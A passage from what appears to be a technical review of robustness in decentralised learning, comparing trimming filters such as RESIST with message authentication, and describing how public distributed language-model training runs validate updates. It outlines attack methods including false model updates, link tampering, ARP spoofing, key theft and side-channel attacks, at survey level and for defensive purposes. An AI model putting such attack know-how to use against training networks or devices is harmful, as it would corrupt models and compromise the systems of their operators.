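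Baruch and colleagues tested similar shifts on CIFAR-10. With plain averaging, moving a fifth of the workers by one standard deviation shifted the average by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced accuracy by 28%. Moving every worker by 0.5 standard deviations reduced accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. A shift of 0.3 lies between these cases. The training methods differ too much to predict RESIST's accuracy from these figures, and on MNIST a shift of 0.36 had only a minor effect. But the permitted attack could plausibly reduce accuracy by far more than 0.6 points on a task like CIFAR-10.

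By the same calculation, one enormous false value at each of eight nodes would shift the network's average by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The experiments therefore included too few false messages to show whether such shifts are a serious problem for RESIST.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

Later researchers adopted the attack from 2019 as a standard test. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) strengthens it by adapting it to the defence. The attacker tries to find the size of shift that moves the server's filtered result furthest from the honest average, instead of fixing the size in advance. The server in these tests uses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, so the same attack would be a natural test for RESIST.

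*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* also uses the attack in its MNIST tests, which have no server. The other two attacks in those tests are reversed signs and inner product manipulation, which is meant to make the combined update point away from the true gradient.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) reports good accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% bad nodes, under attacks including the one from 2019. In each round, every node requests models from a new random set of nodes and filters what it receives. Bad nodes can send models only when an honest node asks, so they cannot concentrate their attack on one victim. The number of nodes each node asks needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the network.

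This protection depends on the attacker controlling a fixed set of nodes. An attacker who can alter up to b messages on the links into each node could wait to see which models the node requests, then alter b of those. Random requests would then reduce the total number of messages but not the number of false ones, so a larger share would be false.

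## Tampering and message authentication in real networks

The standard defence against altered messages is to authenticate them, so that nodes can recognise and discard false ones. This stops an attacker on a link from inserting values of its choice. It may not remove the need for filtering, however, because authentication cannot make messages arrive and does not help if the attacker controls the sender.

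### How authentication turns tampering into loss

A message authentication code relies on a secret key that only the sender and the receiver hold. For a model sent from node i to node j, it works as follows:

1. Node i combines its model with both nodes' names and the round number.
2. It computes a short tag from this message and the key, and sends the message with the tag.
3. Node j computes the tag again from the message it received and its own copy of the key.
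4. If the tags match, j uses the model. Otherwise j discards it.

An attacker who changes even a single bit of a message needs a new tag, and cannot feasibly compute one without the key. The round number prevents replays, in which the attacker resends an old message with its valid tag.

A digital signature uses two keys instead. Node i signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Other nodes can therefore pass on a signed model without weakening the proof that it came from node i. An encrypted model still needs a tag or signature, because in some encryption modes an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted model.

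Fang and colleagues argue that defences based on private keys or shared secrets do not suit networks without secure links. However, signatures work over insecure links if the nodes already have each other's genuine public keys, for example from when a technician installed the devices. The objection is stronger when strangers join a network and nobody can vouch for their keys.

In the earlier example of five fully connected nodes, shifting one message by 1,000 in every round moved the mean by 400. With authentication, the receiver rejects the altered message and adds that message's weight to its own model's weight, so the size of the shift no longer matters. If all the nodes also have the same data, the attack has no effect.

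Lost messages still cause bias if the nodes' data differ. In the earlier example where node 5 is the outlier, an attacker who ruins every message from node 5 to node 1 cuts node 5's long-run weight from 0.20 to 0.15. With a small step size, plain averaging then settles near 1.5 instead of the correct answer, 2.

### What an attacker can still do

The attacker can block everything node 5 sends, and the other four nodes then settle at 0. But they can detect that node 5's messages are missing, which forged messages would have hidden, and they could stop training or look for another route. If node 5 can still reach one neighbour, that neighbour can forward signed copies of node 5's model. An attacker limited to one incoming link per node cannot block both the copy and the original at the same receiver.

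Liu and colleagues suggest using physically isolated, access-controlled connections for the trusted links that their proofs assume. These connections would make messages harder to forge and to block.

Authentication fails if an attacker steals the keys. *IoT and Man-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Fereidouni, Fadeitcheva and Zalai, 2025) describes how hackers entered the systems of the camera company Verkada in 2021 using credentials stored on a server. The paper also describes side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a device's keys from its power use or timing.

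The software that checks messages can be faulty too. An attacker may trick a device into using an unencrypted connection, or exploit a server with outdated settings. The Terrapin flaw, disclosed in late 2023, let an attacker on the network path delete messages from supposedly secure SSH sessions by manipulating sequence numbers. In a white paper on phone apps for cars, the industry group COVESA explains how attackers can defeat common protections. The strongest protection it covers combines certificate pinning, where an app accepts only certificates fixed in advance, with checks that nobody has tampered with the stored certificate data.

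An attacker who takes over a device can change its model before the device signs it, so every neighbour receives a false model with a valid signature. RESIST's theory also covers this node attack if the network is well enough connected.

### Evidence from sensor networks and connected devices

In 2016, Conti, Dragoni and Lesyk surveyed man-in-the-middle attacks and classified them by how the attacker impersonates the parties. Fereidouni and colleagues review these attacks on connected devices such as sensors, cameras and industrial machines. They cite an earlier estimate that 98% of traffic between such devices is unencrypted, and note that many devices have too little memory, processing power or battery for strong defences.

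One common technique, ARP spoofing, exploits the lack of authentication in the protocol that matches internet addresses to hardware addresses on a local network. An attacker tells a device that the router's internet address belongs to the attacker's machine, and tells the router that the device's address does too. Traffic between the device and the router then passes through the attacker's machine. In sensor networks that send their readings through a central broker, an attacker can run a false broker that changes messages before passing them on.

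These techniques fit poorly with an attack budget of b links per node. If all of a node's traffic goes through one router, an attacker between the node and the router can alter every incoming message. Trimming fails in that case because no unaltered messages remain to limit the effect of the altered ones. With authentication, the node would reject all the messages and train alone.

The surveys cover how such attacks work in much more detail than how often they happen. Fereidouni and colleagues give three real-world examples: Verkada, Terrapin and the 2017 data breach at the credit company Equifax. None involves altered sensor readings, and Terrapin is a vulnerability rather than an attack on a particular victim. The evidence on smart grids in the earlier sections comes from mathematical analysis rather than records of incidents.

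Alex Hinchliffe, an analyst at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says in *How common are man-in-the-middle attacks?* that these attacks are "not incredibly prevalent". He bases this on anecdotal reports, and says attackers can often achieve the same goals more easily with malware on the victim's own system. CIO's *What is a man-in-the-middle attack?* (2019) adds that attackers can get around encryption by redirecting people to fake websites. If Hinchliffe is right, compromised devices may be a bigger threat to decentralised learning than messages altered in transit.

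### Measured costs on small devices

In *Mitigating communications threats in decentralized federated learning through moving target defense*, Martínez Beltrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of protecting messages in a working system. They trained a small neural network on the MNIST handwritten digits for an hour, first on eight single-board computers (five Raspberry Pi 4s and three Rock64s) and then on 50 virtual devices.

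The system encrypts models with AES, a standard cipher, and uses RSA, a public-key method, to exchange the AES keys. A central controller authenticates each node and manages the keys. A further option is moving target defence, in which nodes choose random neighbours each round and keep changing their network addresses. Each node sends its neighbours its next address in an encrypted message.

The table gives averages per device. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

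| Devices | Measure | No security | Encryption | Encryption and moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 boards | F1 score | 97% | 94% | 92.5% |
| 8 boards | Processor use | 54.4% | 60.7% | 63% |
| 8 boards | Memory use | 32% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| 8 boards | Network traffic | 110.1 MB | 185.1 MB | 226 MB |
| 8 boards | Latency | 61 ms | 63 ms | 64 ms |
| 50 virtual | F1 score | 98.9% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
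| 50 virtual | Processor use | 62.4% | 66.1% | 68% |
| 50 virtual | Memory use | 27% | 29.5% | 31% |
| 50 virtual | Network traffic | 429.9 MB | 448.4 MB | 480.8 MB |
| 50 virtual | Latency | 52 ms | 52 ms | 53 ms |

The extra load on processors and memory is modest, even on cheap boards. Encryption probably didn't cause most of the drop in F1 score, which looks more serious. Decryption recovers exactly the model that the sender encrypted, so encryption can lower accuracy only by slowing training down. The unsecured runs also had no attacker, while the secured ones apparently faced an eclipse attack, which tries to cut one node off from the rest. A fair comparison would use the same attack, or none, in all three configurations.

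The traffic figures are also puzzling. Traffic was 68% higher with encryption on the boards but only 4% higher on the virtual devices. AES barely lengthens a message, so something else must explain most of the increase on the boards. Authentication need not add much traffic either. A typical 64-byte signature adds about 0.002% to the size of a model with a million four-byte parameters.

### How current training runs exchange updates

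Several groups have trained language models on computers spread across the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that lets anyone contribute and pays people according to how useful their updates are. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues later used it to train a much larger model (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues trained a reasoning model on text that outside contributors generated (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days with 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards (*Agora*, 2026).

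| Run | Parameters | How data travel | Main checks | Who combines the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | 1.2 billion | Through cloud storage | A validator tests whether updates reduce the loss | Each participant, using the validator's selection |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Contributors submit text; relay servers distribute the model | Validators recheck the text; receivers check the model files | Trusted central nodes |
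| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Through cloud storage | Gauntlet's tests, plus limits on the size of updates | Each participant, using the validator's selection |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Over direct connections | Signed credentials | The operator's own nodes |

None of these four runs averages models among peers without a coordinator. Avraham and colleagues state that theirs "was not decentralized". Psyche, a network from the AI company Nous Research, comes closer. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, its nodes share training results with one another over encrypted and authenticated connections, and some nodes, called witnesses, verify the results. But Psyche still has a coordinator, which Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes as a program on a blockchain with authority over the state of each run.

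INTELLECT-2 uses an integrity check that turns tampering into message loss. After downloading a model, each contributor's machine computes the file's SHA-256 hash and compares it with the one the training nodes published. If they differ, the machine discards the file and tries the next version. Anyone can compute a hash without a secret key, so the check works only if the published hash arrives unaltered. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting contributors pass models to each other, but decided against it because this would expose contributors' network addresses to malicious peers.

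In Agora, a central service signs a credential that ties each node's identity to its public key. When two nodes connect, each can check the other's credential and verify that the other holds the matching private key without contacting the service again. The credentials expire quickly, so the operator can exclude a node by refusing to renew its credential.

An attacker who only slowed a node's traffic might still push an honest contributor out of Agora, because a node shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds. The node can rejoin, but if its model is out of date, it must spend 500 training steps catching up before it counts again.

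Gauntlet checks what an update does as well as where it comes from. The validator takes a small step in the direction of the update and measures whether the loss falls. A harmful update can still be accepted once before the validator lowers its sender's score. Lidin and colleagues scale every update to the same length rather than use more sophisticated defences against bad participants, many of which they say add significant overhead or slow convergence. Each round combines 15 equally weighted updates, so a false update gets a fifteenth of the weight, however large it was before scaling.

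Participants in Gauntlet also publish a few of their model's parameters, which the validator compares with its own. If an attacker altered the updates that an honest participant downloads, that participant's model would drift away from the validator's. The comparison could detect this drift, but the validator would penalise the honest participant for it.

Researchers are also developing methods that avoid global averaging. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), each machine can average with one peer per round, and the pairs change over time. *SPICE* (2026) compresses what the peers exchange. These are training methods, not public runs like those above. RESIST's filter would not work with one message per round, because trimming needs at least three messages even for b = 1.

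There are no known link attacks on decentralised training runs. This is weak evidence that such runs are safe, since there have been few of them and a small, steady shift in the transmitted values could pass for ordinary noise.

### When to filter authenticated messages

Filtering adds protection when false messages can carry valid tags, which can happen if strangers may join the network, attackers can capture or hack devices, or someone steals keys. Authentication also makes filtering easier. If it stops all tampering on links and messages still arrive, false values can come only from nodes the attacker controls. A complete network then needs only M > 3b, the condition for b bad nodes, rather than M > 4b.

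A node can also trim less after it has rejected some messages. Suppose it has ten neighbours and at most b = 2 of their messages can be false. RESIST would keep six of the ten values. If two messages fail authentication, the node has found all the false ones and can keep the other eight.

Filtering mainly reduces accuracy when one organisation controls all the devices, its keys are safe and the only threat is on the links. In the outlier example, trimming settles near 0 with or without the attack on node 5's messages to node 1, while plain averaging with authenticated messages comes much closer to the correct answer. Filtering loses much less accuracy when all the nodes have similar data, and a network's owners might then accept the loss as protection against a stolen key.
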